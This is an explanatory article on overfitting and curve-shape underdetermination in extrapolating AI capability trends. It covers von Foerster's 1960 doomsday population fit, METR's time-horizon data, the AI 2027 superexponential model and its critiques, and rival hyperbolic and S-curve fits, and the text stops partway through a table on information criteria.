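# Overfitting in trend extrapolation and superexponential AI timeline fits

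## Time horizons, growth curves and overfitting

Trend extrapolation is the practice of fitting a curve to past measurements and using it to predict future values. Its best-known hazard is overfitting, in which a curve with too many adjustable constants fits the random errors in the data as well as the trend, and so predicts new data badly. A related hazard is that different curves can fit a short series about equally well and diverge only later. Both hazards became matters of dispute in AI forecasting after March 2025, when the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) published measurements of the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete. Other forecasters soon extrapolated from those measurements. The scenario AI 2027 did so with a curve steeper than an exponential.

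### The 1960 population forecast

An older forecast shows the difficulty with the outcome already known. In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a cybernetics researcher, published a paper in *Science* with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot under the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. If births and deaths per person stay constant, a population grows exponentially. Von Foerster and his co-authors proposed that humans are different: people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population copes better with its environment, and growth per person rises with the number of people. Their equation was

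dN/dt = a₀ · N^(1 + 1/k)

where N is the population and a₀ and k are constants. Its solution is

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

which goes to infinity at the date t₀. The best fit to the 24 estimates had t₀ = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, with K = 1.79 × 10¹¹ and k = 0.99. With k so close to 1 the curve is a plain hyperbola: population equals a constant divided by the years remaining, and each doubling takes about half of the time then left. By this arithmetic, as Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, points out, population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. The exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

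The formula matched the estimates with a typical error of about 7 percent, and it matched new counts for three decades. The historian MacEachern (2026), in *Scientists predicted Friday Nov. 13, 2026 would be ‘Doomsday’*, dates the divergence to around 1993, but Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has population still ahead of the curve in 1994. The gap then widened quickly. For mid-2023 the formula gives about 54 billion people, compared with 8.06 billion in the World Bank data that Yakovenko (2025) used to re-examine it in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*. On 13 November 2026 the population was about 8.3 billion, according to the United Nations projection in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). The projection in the US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) is slightly lower, at 8.2 billion for July.

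The yearly growth rate of the world's population peaked in 1963 at over 2 percent and has since more than halved, according to Ortiz-Ospina (2026) in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, whereas von Foerster's formula requires it to rise every year. Population did not fall below the formula's curve until some thirty years after the peak, because it had been running ahead of the curve in the 1960s. Cohen told Gibbs that the formula failed because von Foerster made no allowance for people choosing to have fewer children.

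### METR's time horizon

The AI forecasts use a quantity called the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled human. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took a person about a second and the longest around 30 hours. Professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of the successful times set each task's length. Each AI system made about eight attempts at each task. The horizon measures task difficulty, not the time an AI system spends working, which is typically several times shorter.

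The calculation has two steps. In step one the researchers fit a logistic curve to each AI system separately, running from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, p is the probability that the AI system succeeds, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which equals one half at x = 0. So p is 50 percent exactly when t equals h, and h is the 50 percent horizon. The constant β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The same curve gives an 80 percent horizon, which is shorter than h by a factor of 4^(1/β) if the logarithms are natural. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found horizons of 59 minutes at 50 percent and around 15 minutes at 80 percent. The ratio is about four, which puts β near 1.

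The curve is a rough summary, because success rates jump at the one-minute mark, where one set of tasks gives way to another, and tasks of equal length vary widely in difficulty for a machine. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third of them and failed every time at another third.

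In the second step, the researchers plot the logarithm of each AI system's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. For models from 2019 to early 2025, the doubling time was 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95 percent interval of 171 to 249 days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, reported as "around 50 minutes" in the paper's abstract and 59 minutes in its body. The 80 percent horizons were much shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 213 days.

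This line is fitted to few systems. Kwa and colleagues count 13 frontier models in their introduction and 11 in their summary. The oldest were so weak that the researchers needed 66 new tasks, each lasting 30 seconds or less, to measure them, and they assigned GPT-2, from 2019, a score of zero on all longer tasks. The estimated doubling time also depends on which models are included. It was 191 days for models from 2023 onwards, without the very short tasks, and 104 days for models from 2024 alone. Growth may therefore have sped up in 2024, but only six models dated from 2024–25, and Kwa and colleagues found the difference hard to distinguish from noise.

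### Growth curves and their doubling times

The doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double, shows whether the pace of growth is changing. Under exponential growth it is constant. Superexponential growth is any growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking. Some superexponential curves speed up forever but have a finite value on every date. Others, including the 1960 hyperbola, reach infinity on a particular date, called a finite-time singularity, after which the formula has no meaning. Under S-shaped growth, the doubling time lengthens and the curve levels off below a ceiling.

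The table shows four hypothetical trends. Each starts at a time horizon of one hour and takes eight months to double for the first time. The S-shaped curve has a ceiling of 16 hours.

| Growth | Months taken by doublings 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Horizon after two years | Horizon after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 hours | 64 hours |
| Superexponential, no singularity | 8, 6.8, 6.0, 5.4 | 12 hours | 512 hours |
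| Superexponential, hyperbola | 8, 4, 2, 1 | none (infinite at month 16) | none |
| S-shaped | 8, 8.9, 11.5, never | 6.3 hours | 13.9 hours |

Four months after the start, all four curves lie between 1.33 and 1.42 hours, and at eight months they are all at exactly two hours. Someone with only those eight months of data, with realistic measurement error, could not tell the curves apart.

An infinite time horizon is a coherent idea, unlike an infinite population. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI able to complete every task that human experts can, at the required success rate, would have no upper limit on the length of its tasks. If anyone builds such a system, the long-run trend must at some point be faster than exponential. But this does not establish when that would happen, or that the speed-up is already visible in a handful of early models.

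### Overfitting and underdetermination

Every measured horizon differs from the underlying trend by some random amount, called noise, because a different sample of tasks would have produced a different number. A straight line has two adjustable constants. Adding a third never worsens the in-sample fit, which is how closely the curve matches the data used to choose it. With eleven constants, a polynomial can pass through eleven points exactly. The fit can improve whether the added bend follows the trend or the noise, and a curve that follows the noise is overfitted. The usual way to detect overfitting is an out-of-sample test, which checks the curve against data that wasn't used to choose it. An overfitted curve matches the new points badly even though it matched the old ones well.

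Underdetermination occurs when several curves fit the data about equally well but predict different futures. It requires only that the data come from a stretch where the candidate curves run close together. The data need not be unusually noisy, and the curves need not have surplus constants. For example, a hyperbola with its exponent fixed at 1 has two constants, the same number as an exponential.

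The population forecast was underdetermined much more than it was overfitted. Von Foerster and his co-authors fitted only three constants to 24 estimates, and their curve passed out-of-sample tests for thirty years. But the data never fixed the date of the singularity precisely. Yakovenko reports that Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, working with data up to 2000, tried singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050 and found corresponding exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. On a web page with an adjustable version of the curve, *End of the world in 2026?*, readers can move doomsday to about 2100 and set the exponent to 1.17, which also fits reasonably well.

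Nor did the data establish that there would be a singularity at all. Yakovenko replaces the hyperbola with

N = C / √((t_s − t)² + τ²)

where t_s is 2030 and τ is 32 years. Long before 2030 the extra term hardly matters and the curve looks hyperbolic; close to 2030 it bends over into a peak. In 1960 it lies about 9 percent below the hyperbola with the same constants, which is little more than the 7 percent scatter in the original data. One curve ends in infinity and the other in a shrinking population, and in 1960 there was hardly any way to choose between them by looking at the fit.

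Yakovenko's version used data up to 2023, but it already looks doubtful. It peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030. The United Nations projection for mid-2026 is above that level, although he fitted World Bank counts, which run slightly lower. The Census Bureau expects population to keep rising until 2092.

Disputes over AI timelines often treat overfitting and choosing the wrong curve shape as one problem, although the remedies differ. Penalising extra constants guards against overfitting, but it cannot decide between two curves that have the same number of them. More measurements from the same period average out noise, but telling the curves apart takes measurements from the period where they diverge, or a reason outside the data to prefer one. METR declines to fit an S-shaped curve because its left side looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can move the ceiling enormously.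 METR also compared its straight line with a hyperbola and preferred the line, but later critics reopened the comparison.

### Extrapolation and error intervals

Extrapolation magnifies both hazards because small differences within the data grow with distance from it. An error in the level of a trend matters least. If every horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, the arrival dates would move by only about two years, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a shorter post with the same title as the paper. The effect of an error in the slope grows with time. Five years contain 10.7 doublings at 171 days each but only 7.3 at 249 days, so the horizons at the two ends of the 95 percent interval differ tenfold. The effect of an error in the curvature grows even faster. In the table, the first superexponential curve agrees with the exponential at eight months, is 50 percent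 higher after two years, and is eight times as high after four.

Near a singularity, an extrapolation that is short in years can span an unlimited number of doublings. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought their extrapolation was modest because it went only 4 percent beyond a record two thousand years long. But their fitted curve for world population doubles infinitely many times between 1958 and their "doomsday", the date when the curve reaches infinity.

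Error intervals give less protection here than they seem to. Kwa and colleagues computed theirs by bootstrapping. They randomly resampled tasks and attempts from their own data 10,000 times, fitted a line each time, and measured how much the slopes varied. This captures the uncertainty from which tasks and attempts happened to be included, but not the uncertainty about whether a straight line is right, because all 10,000 fits are straight lines. The 1960 interval of 5.5 years either way, from 2021 to 2032, had the same defect. An interval around the date when a curve reaches infinity, however wide, doesn't include the possibility that the date never comes.

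For METR's trend, the omission is large enough to measure. Kwa and colleagues extended the line to tasks that take a person a working month (167 hours) and obtained an 80 percent interval from late 2028 to early 2031, a little over two years. METR, warning of "substantial model error", notes that fitting the same kind of line to only the 2024 and 2025 models brings the date forward by about two and a half years. This one choice about which data to include therefore moves the forecast by more than the full width of the interval, even without changing the shape of the curve. Kwa and colleagues say most of their uncertainty comes from possible changes in the growth rate and from how closely their tasks resemble real work, neither of which the interval includes.

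## The AI 2027 timelines model and titotal's critique

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story in which AI systems become superintelligent in 2027. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in April 2025 with several research supplements. One supplement forecasts when the superhuman coder will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. In the story, this happens in March 2027. Two months after publication, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a detailed critique of the forecast's equations and code.

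### How the model works

The supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), contains two models. The simpler one, called time-horizon extension, starts from METR's 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and assumes a doubling time of 4.5 months. That doubling time is a compromise between METR's long-run figure of seven months, 3.5 months for 2024 onwards, and 2.5 months on another coding benchmark. Eli Lifland chose ten working years (20,000 hours) as the horizon a superhuman coder would need, and Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 working months (about 250 hours).

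Lifland then put 45 percent probability on exponential growth, 45 percent on superexponential and 10 percent on slower than exponential, while Jurkovic put 50, 40 and 10. In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, so the first three take 4.5, 4.05 and 3.65 months. A program simulated the future many times, drawing most of the constants at random from ranges the two had chosen.

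Every simulation also assumed that AI systems would speed up AI research. Lifland and Jurkovic attributed half of AI progress to computing power and half to better algorithms, and applied the speedup only to the algorithmic half. Algorithmic progress started at about 1.1 times its 2024 speed and rose, by the arrival of the superhuman coder, to 8.5 times in Lifland's estimate and 5.5 times in Jurkovic's. As a result, even the simulations labelled "exponential" show faster-than-exponential growth in calendar time.

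The other model, benchmarks-and-gaps, starts from the date when AI systems match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. It then adds time for further obstacles, such as large codebases and vague instructions. Lifland trusted this model more, and the shape of the horizon curve matters less in it. But titotal (2025) found in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the code never used the curve the AI 2027 team had fitted to RE-Bench scores, and instead used the team's own estimates of the date. The team defended such adjustments, clarified the write-up, and later dropped RE-Bench.

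### The superexponential curve as a formula

The write-up describes the superexponential curve only in words, and titotal worked out the equation. Let H₀ be the starting horizon, T₀ the first doubling time, and a the fraction by which each doubling shortens. The doublings take T₀, T₀(1 − a), T₀(1 − a)² and so on, so the first n of them take

t = T₀ · (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) / a

Solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − at/T₀) / ln(1 − a)

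and because H = H₀ · 2ⁿ, the horizon at time t is

H = H₀ · (1 − at/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a))

With a = 0.1, the exponent is about −6.6. The bracket reaches zero and the horizon becomes infinite at t = T₀/a = 45 months, which is January 2029 counting from April 2025. With t in months, the formula becomes H = H₀ · (45 / (45 − t))^6.6. This is a hyperbola like von Foerster's, but with an exponent of 6.6 instead of about 1, so each doubling takes a tenth of the time left before the singularity instead of half.

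The table compares this curve with an exponential that has the same start, before any research speedup.

| Months after the start | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours (5 working years) |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

The starting horizon does not appear in T₀/a, so it has no effect on the date of the singularity. A Reddit user, mambo-12345, reran the simulation from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The peak stayed early because each doubling takes less time than the one before. From 15 minutes, the horizon reaches ten working years after 16 doublings, or 37 months. From 15 nanoseconds, it needs 52, but the extra 36 add only eight months. If every doubling took 4.5 months, those 36 would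 add more than 13 years.

The forecasters replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the starting doubling time, because how easy a doubling is depends on how capable AI systems already are. By the 10 percent rule, an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would need about 16 years for its next doubling, and its horizon would become infinite after 163 years. This is a fair answer to the example, but the date of the singularity still depends entirely on T₀ and a, and only T₀ came from measurements.

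The forecasters drew T₀ at random from a range but kept a at 10 percent in every simulation, and titotal found no explanation for that value. The singularity would come after 90 months if a were 5 percent and after 30 months if it were 15 percent. Lifland had already begun to vary a in a May 2025 update, which moved his median date by only one month. A range centred on 10 percent mainly widens a forecast and need not move its median, so the small shift doesn't show that a is unimportant.

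### Arguments for superexponential growth

The original write-up gave several reasons to expect superexponential growth, including the faster doubling since 2024. titotal answered that a few data points showing faster growth could equally reflect a switch to a faster exponential or a one-time gain from new training methods. The forecasters agreed that this evidence was weak.

The forecasters gave another reason in a footnote: companies used to wait longer before releasing a model (a rumoured seven months for GPT-4, against one month for Grok 3). titotal pointed out that this supports the opposite conclusion, because if the older models existed long before their release dates, progress since then took longer than the dates suggest. The forecasters conceded the point.

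That left two conceptual arguments. The first is that lengthening a task adds less difficulty when the task is already long. Under the 10 percent rule, going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks should take about 63 percent as long as going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks, because a working month is a little over four doublings longer than a working day. titotal doubted this argument because language models learn from examples, and there are far more worked examples of short tasks than of long ones.

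In December 2025 the forecasters published a fuller version of the argument. They wrote that tasks of a few minutes depend mostly on specialised knowledge, which comes in many unrelated pieces, while tasks of months or years depend more on planning, dividing up the work, and noticing and correcting mistakes. An AI that improves at these skills therefore improves at almost all long tasks at once. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* similarly argues that an AI that keeps finding and fixing its own mistakes can finish a task of any length, so beyond some point each doubling of task length is easier than the last. It argues that AI systems have already passed that point, but only on software tasks whose results are easy to check.

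The second conceptual argument, which Kwa and colleagues had also made, is that an AI able to do every task humans can would have an infinite horizon. But METR scores AI systems on their absolute success rate, so the horizon stays finite if success keeps falling as tasks get longer. The original write-up mentioned the argument without endorsing it. By December the forecasters were more confident in it and thought they should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45 percent.

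Both arguments are strongest for tasks far longer than any METR had measured. Lifland's intuition was that strong acceleration would begin at horizons of weeks to months, and he thought the 10 percent rule was too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones. But in the April model, acceleration began at 15 minutes. His May update delayed it in most simulations. titotal objected that Lifland could then no longer cite the recent speed-up in METR's data as a justification, since growth in those simulations was still exponential at the start. Neither argument gives a reason to choose a hyperbola with a = 0.1 over other accelerating curves. In their June reply to the critique, Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo called the choice of function "fairly arbitrary", though they found it more plausible than titotal's alternative.

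### The backcast and the speedup bug

A backcast runs a forecasting model backwards to see whether it reproduces the past. When titotal did this, the model implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66 percent faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI assistants had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30 percent. With the research speedup included, the superexponential curve also missed METR's older horizon measurements, and the exponential curve matched them only loosely.

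The forecasters traced much of the problem to a bug. They had meant to interpolate the gain from AI assistance, meaning the speed multiplier minus 1. Halfway between multipliers of 1.1 and 8.5, the gain should be the geometric mean of 0.1 and 7.5, which is 0.87, so the multiplier should be 1.87. The code instead took the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. The error overstated how much AI would speed up research in the near future. When the model was run backwards in time, the error also pushed the multiplier below 1, which would mean that AI assistants had once slowed research down.

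Fixing the bug moved the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later. The forecasters had also made changes in response to another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of their own. Together, the corrections moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 to about 30 percent. The forecasters described this as a substantial change but a normal one in a young field.

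With the bug fixed, the superexponential backcast fitted much better and the exponential one worse. The forecasters attributed the good fit largely to luck, since they had not run a backcast before publishing. The fit is also weak evidence for the superexponential shape, because the exponential it was compared with had a doubling time of 4.5 months, too short for the earlier years. GPT-3's 80 percent horizon was about two seconds, almost nine doublings below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and the two models came out 57 months apart. In a rough calculation that ignores research speedups, those doublings would take about 40 months at a constant 4.5 months each, and 69 months under the 10 percent rule run backwards. METR's constant doubling time of seven months gives 62 months, which is closer to the actual gap than either.

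### The publicised graph

The AI 2027 website illustrated the forecast with a graph of METR's data and a steeply rising curve. According to the caption, each doubling got 15 percent easier, but the model used 10 percent. titotal established that the curve did not come from the model, and Lifland confirmed that he had meant it only as a rough illustration. The graph also omitted GPT-2 and GPT-3, which made the fit look better, and placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who wrote the text of the story, had both shared versions of the graph with new measurements added, as tentative support for AI 2027's prediction.

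The forecasters apologised and revised the graph. They later found that the curve also had a bug, which applied the 15 percent to doublings of the horizon's logarithm instead of doublings of the horizon. They thought the mistake had not made their forecast look better supported, because the published curve was higher in 2025 than a typical simulation with a superhuman coder in March 2027, and new measurements would have looked like stronger support beside the real model. They may be right, but readers who checked new measurements against the graph were still not testing the forecast.

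### Six curves for the same data

To show how little the data could settle, titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 points, each with three adjustable constants. The first was the AI 2027 hyperbola without the research speedup. Its best fit had a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes, a first doubling time of 4.6 months and a = 8.4 percent. The second, which titotal named "quadexp", makes the logarithm of the horizon a quadratic function of time. Its doublings keep getting faster, but the horizon is finite on every date. The two curves fitted the data almost equally well, but by 2030 the hyperbola had reached infinity, while quadexp gave a horizon of a few months.

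Another comparison used six curves, each with a plausible justification, which in some cases included a reason for ignoring the oldest points. The table shows when each curve reaches the horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland required for a superhuman coder.

| Curve in titotal's comparison | Jurkovic's 1.5 months | Lifland's 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter, starting from the 2024–25 pace | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
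| AI 2027 superexponential with research speedup | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–25 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-shaped, with a ceiling of 10 hours | never | never |

titotal endorsed none of them. The forecasters liked the comparison and said it would have been at home on their own blog.

titotal also warned that complicated models risk overfitting, and counted nine parameters in the full time-horizon model. But Lifland and Jurkovic had not fitted their curve to the data. They took the starting horizon from one measurement, settled on a doubling time after weighing several estimates, and chose the parameter a by judgement. A curve produced this way can be wrong, but not because it followed the noise in 11 points. The problem was mostly underdetermination: many curve shapes were consistent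 with the measurements, and the forecasters chose among them based on their expectations. titotal came closer to this problem with a second warning, that a complicated model makes it easy for its makers to smuggle in the answer they want.

### The case for an imperfect model

In their June reply, Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal, paid a $500 bounty for the mistakes found, and kept their main conclusion that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. They called their model the "least bad" one and challenged critics to build a better one. They argued that data could not yet support every part of the model, but that leaving out an important factor would also distort the result. In December they added that people make decisions that depend on AI timelines anyway, such as whether to start law school, and that a model combined with intuition is a better guide than intuition alone.

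titotal offered no rival model and recommended plans that would hold up however AI develops. Lifland mostly agreed, but replied that such plans still require a rough idea of which futures are likely. In the same discussion, Gregory Lewis proposed a wide collection of models, including some in which progress stalls, with very little weight on AI 2027's. That would deal with underdetermination more directly than further work on a single curve. The April model did include three growth patterns, but none of them had a ceiling.

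### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the team replaced both models with the AI Futures Model, introduced in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). It extrapolates time horizons against effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. The horizon trend therefore slows if investment in computing slows, and speeds up as AI takes over more research. With Lifland's median settings, the superhuman coder arrives in December 2031, compared with January 2027 in the superexponential version of the old model. About two of the five extra years come from a smaller research speedup before that milestone. The rest come from slower growth in computing power and staff, the computing needs of experiments, and revised estimates of other constants.

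The 10 percent rule remains in the model as a parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor. If it is 0.9, each doubling of the horizon takes 0.9 times as much logarithmic growth in effective compute as the one before. A value of 1 gives exponential growth, and values above 1 give slower growth. Lifland's median is 0.92, which he reached partly by estimating how hard successive doublings would be, without first checking what his estimates implied for the parameter. He did not consider the result strong evidence.

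The forecast dates depend heavily on this number. The new model's main milestone is the automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. Under Kokotajlo's settings it arrives in 2029, but a pure exponential delays it to 2034. A member of the team started from the website's initial settings, raised the factor to 0.99, and got January 2040. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that the factor can move the date from 2028 to 2049. The range is wider under some settings partly because the forecasters require different horizons. Lifland's is about 125 years and Kokotajlo's is shorter. A longer horizon takes more doublings, so a small change in the factor has a larger total effect.

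The forecast also depends on the current doubling time. Kokotajlo found that an exponential with the four-month doublings of recent years reaches the automated coder in 2030, only a year later than his superexponential forecast. He thought the recent speed-up was probably not the start of superexponential growth, because other benchmarks, on which he expected no such growth, had sped up too. He thought a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) was a more likely cause, and that companies could not keep expanding it as quickly.

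METR's alternative has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. According to the note, a complex model can be more accurate, but it can also be more sensitive to its assumptions and more prone to overfitting. Longer measurements would help pin down the growth factor, but they become more expensive as the tasks get longer. Kokotajlo worried that METR would have almost stopped measuring horizons by 2027, leaving forecasters unable to tell whether horizons were heading for infinity or still growing exponentially.

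## Hyperbolic, S-shaped and exponential fits to the same data

The AI 2027 forecasters chose the shape of their curve by judgement. Other analysts fitted several shapes to METR's measurements and compared the fits. One comparison favoured a curve that reaches an infinite time horizon within about a year, and another favoured a curve that is already levelling off. Both results depended heavily on how the analysts fitted and scored the curves.

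Kwa and colleagues made the first comparison in an appendix to METR's original paper, fitting a straight line, a hyperbola and an exponential to the horizons of 11 frontier models. The straight line and the hyperbola fitted poorly, while the exponential explained at least 96 percent of the variation. The team also considered a double exponential (an exponential whose exponent itself grows exponentially) and an S-curve, but rejected both because the exponential already fitted so well with two constants that a third would probably fit noise. The appendix gives no error figures for the rejected curves, so readers cannot tell how closely they fitted.

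METR later calculated horizons for other kinds of work. Their doubling times ranged from about 3 months for competition mathematics to about 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that growth in every domain was consistent with an exponential or slightly superexponential trend and showed no sign of a slowdown.

### The hyperbolic fit and its correction

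In 2025, soon after METR had measured GPT-5, a user of the discussion forum LessWrong called Valentin2026 fitted hyperbolas of the form

H = C / (t_s − t)^q

where t_s is the date of the singularity and q is an exponent that he fixed before each fit. This left two constants to adjust, as in an exponential. The idea came from physics, where some quantities grow without limit in this way as a material approaches a phase transition. Even with q = 1, the hyperbola's mean squared error was a third of the exponential's.

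| Exponent q | Date of the singularity | Time from a one-month horizon to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 | about 1 day |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 | 1 month |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 | 3.6 months |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 | 7.4 months |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 | 12 months |

The fit kept improving until q reached 40, but Valentin2026 preferred values of 3 or less. He argued that exponents in physics are usually close to 1, and that an AI that can reliably do month-long tasks should be only a few months from doing tasks of any length. He took the second idea from a post by Nikola Jurkovic, who replied that he had not meant to suggest it.

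The dates in the table depend almost entirely on the choice of q. The growth rate of such a hyperbola is q / (t_s − t), and the data largely fix the growth rate around the newest models. An exponential fitted to the same horizons grows at 1.84 a year, doubling every 4.5 months. To match that rate, t_s − t must be q / 1.84 years, so each extra unit of q delays the singularity by about six and a half months. A hyperbola approaches an exponential as q becomes large. The improvement up to q = 40 therefore suggested that the data suited a nearly exponential curve, with a singularity in the 2040s.

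Another LessWrong user, gjm, read the code and found that the comparison was unequal. Valentin2026 had fitted the hyperbolas to the raw horizons but the exponential to their logarithms, then scored both on raw errors.

Fitting on the raw scale gives long horizons far more weight than fitting on the log scale. Suppose a curve predicts two minutes for a system with a one-minute horizon, and four hours for a system with a two-hour horizon. Both predictions are one doubling too high, so their log errors are equal. The raw errors are 1 minute and 120 minutes, and after squaring, the second counts 14,400 times as much. A raw-scale fit therefore stays close to the few newest systems and is barely affected by the rest. An exponential fitted to logarithms is not pulled toward the newest systems, so it scores badly on raw errors.

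In gjm's rerun, the hyperbola with q = 2, fitted to the raw horizons, had a total error of 0.209, compared with 1.29 for the exponential fitted to logarithms. When gjm fitted the exponential to the raw horizons too, its error fell to 0.107, about half the hyperbola's. With both curves fitted to logarithms, the hyperbola's error was about 6.9, again higher than the exponential's. In a comment under the original post, gjm gave the hyperbola's raw-scale error as 0.141 and did not explain the difference, but the exponential's error is lower than either figure. Valentin2026 agreed that he had made a mistake and added a correction to his post.

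Fitting the curves on equal terms still leaves a choice of scale, which affects the forecast even for an exponential. The raw-scale exponential doubles every 4.5 months, whereas METR's original fit to logarithms gave seven months. The logarithmic scale suits these data better because ordinary least squares assumes that the noise is about the same size at every point. METR (2026) puts its error bars at roughly a factor of two in each direction, so the errors are similar in size when measured in doublings but not in minutes.

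A June 2026 study measured time horizons without chain of thought, the written reasoning that models often produce before answering. A hyperbola again fitted slightly worse than an exponential, and the hyperbolic fit was unstable when the researchers resampled their data.

In theory, too, growth can accelerate without leading to a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) models AI progress as a series of cycles in which each generation of systems helps to build the next. In this model, growth becomes infinite at a finite date only if the length of a cycle can shrink towards zero. Otherwise, growth may be faster than exponential but still finite on every date.

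### An S-curve that had already turned

The opposite forecast came from three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their curve was

h = γ · σ(δ₁ · d + δ₂)

where d is the release date, σ is the logistic function and γ is the ceiling. The best fit had its turning point, where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down, on 6 June 2025. A logistic curve has reached half its ceiling at that point. GPT-5's horizon two months later was about 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve passing close to GPT-5 has a ceiling of at most about four and a half hours, which later systems soon exceeded.

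The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. If the horizons are in minutes, the typical errors are about 5 and 18 minutes. But the S-curve has three constants and the exponential has two. More importantly, Ge and colleagues scored both curves on raw errors. They had fitted the S-curve to minimise those errors, while METR had fitted its exponential to minimise log errors.

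This is the flaw gjm found in the hyperbolic fit, but here it favoured the opposite forecast. The exponential was at the same disadvantage in both comparisons, so a curve fitted to the raw horizons could beat it whether that curve went to infinity or levelled off. An S-curve might still do well in a fairer test. In gjm's rerun, an S-curve with four constants had a lower error than the exponential, but gjm did not see this as a reason to trust the curve's forecast.

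Ge and colleagues also modelled the horizon as the product of two parts, one for a model's basic ability and one for its training in step-by-step reasoning. The mean squared error was 204 when both parts were S-curves and 2,875 when both were exponentials. The second figure is more than eight times the error of METR's single exponential, even though METR's curve is a special case of the two-part exponential, with the reasoning part set to zero. A more flexible curve cannot fit the same data worse if both fits minimise the same error. These fits minimised different errors, because Ge and colleagues estimated the two-part curves from success and failure on individual tasks. The mean squared errors therefore reflect the fitting methods as well as the shapes of the curves.

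Ge and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call the comparison unfair because the fitting methods differ, note that all their tests are in-sample, and consider continued exponential growth plausible. Their stated aim was to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile. The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning has the same aim but a more definite title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

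The two-part model offers an explanation for a slowdown. Its basic part reached its inflection point in November 2024, about when the first reasoning models appeared, and its reasoning part was projected to reach its own in June 2026. On this view, reasoning became the main source of growth just as the older source was running out, and progress would level off unless another breakthrough followed. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so it could not be tested with the data available in February.

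### Penalties for extra constants

Statisticians have standard ways to decide whether a better fit justifies an extra constant. The two best known are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln N − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of constants, N is the number of data points, and L is the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under the best-fitting version of the curve. The curve with the lower score is preferred. AICc corrects AIC for small samples, and *Mono- and Polyauxic Growth Kinetics* (2025), a paper on biological growth curves, gives it as AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(N − k − 1).

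With 15 points and normally distributed errors, a three-constant S-curve beats a two-constant exponential only if it reduces the squared error by the amounts below. The size of the noise is included as one more constant for each curve.

| Criterion | Penalty for the extra constant | Reduction in squared error needed |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | 2 | 12% |
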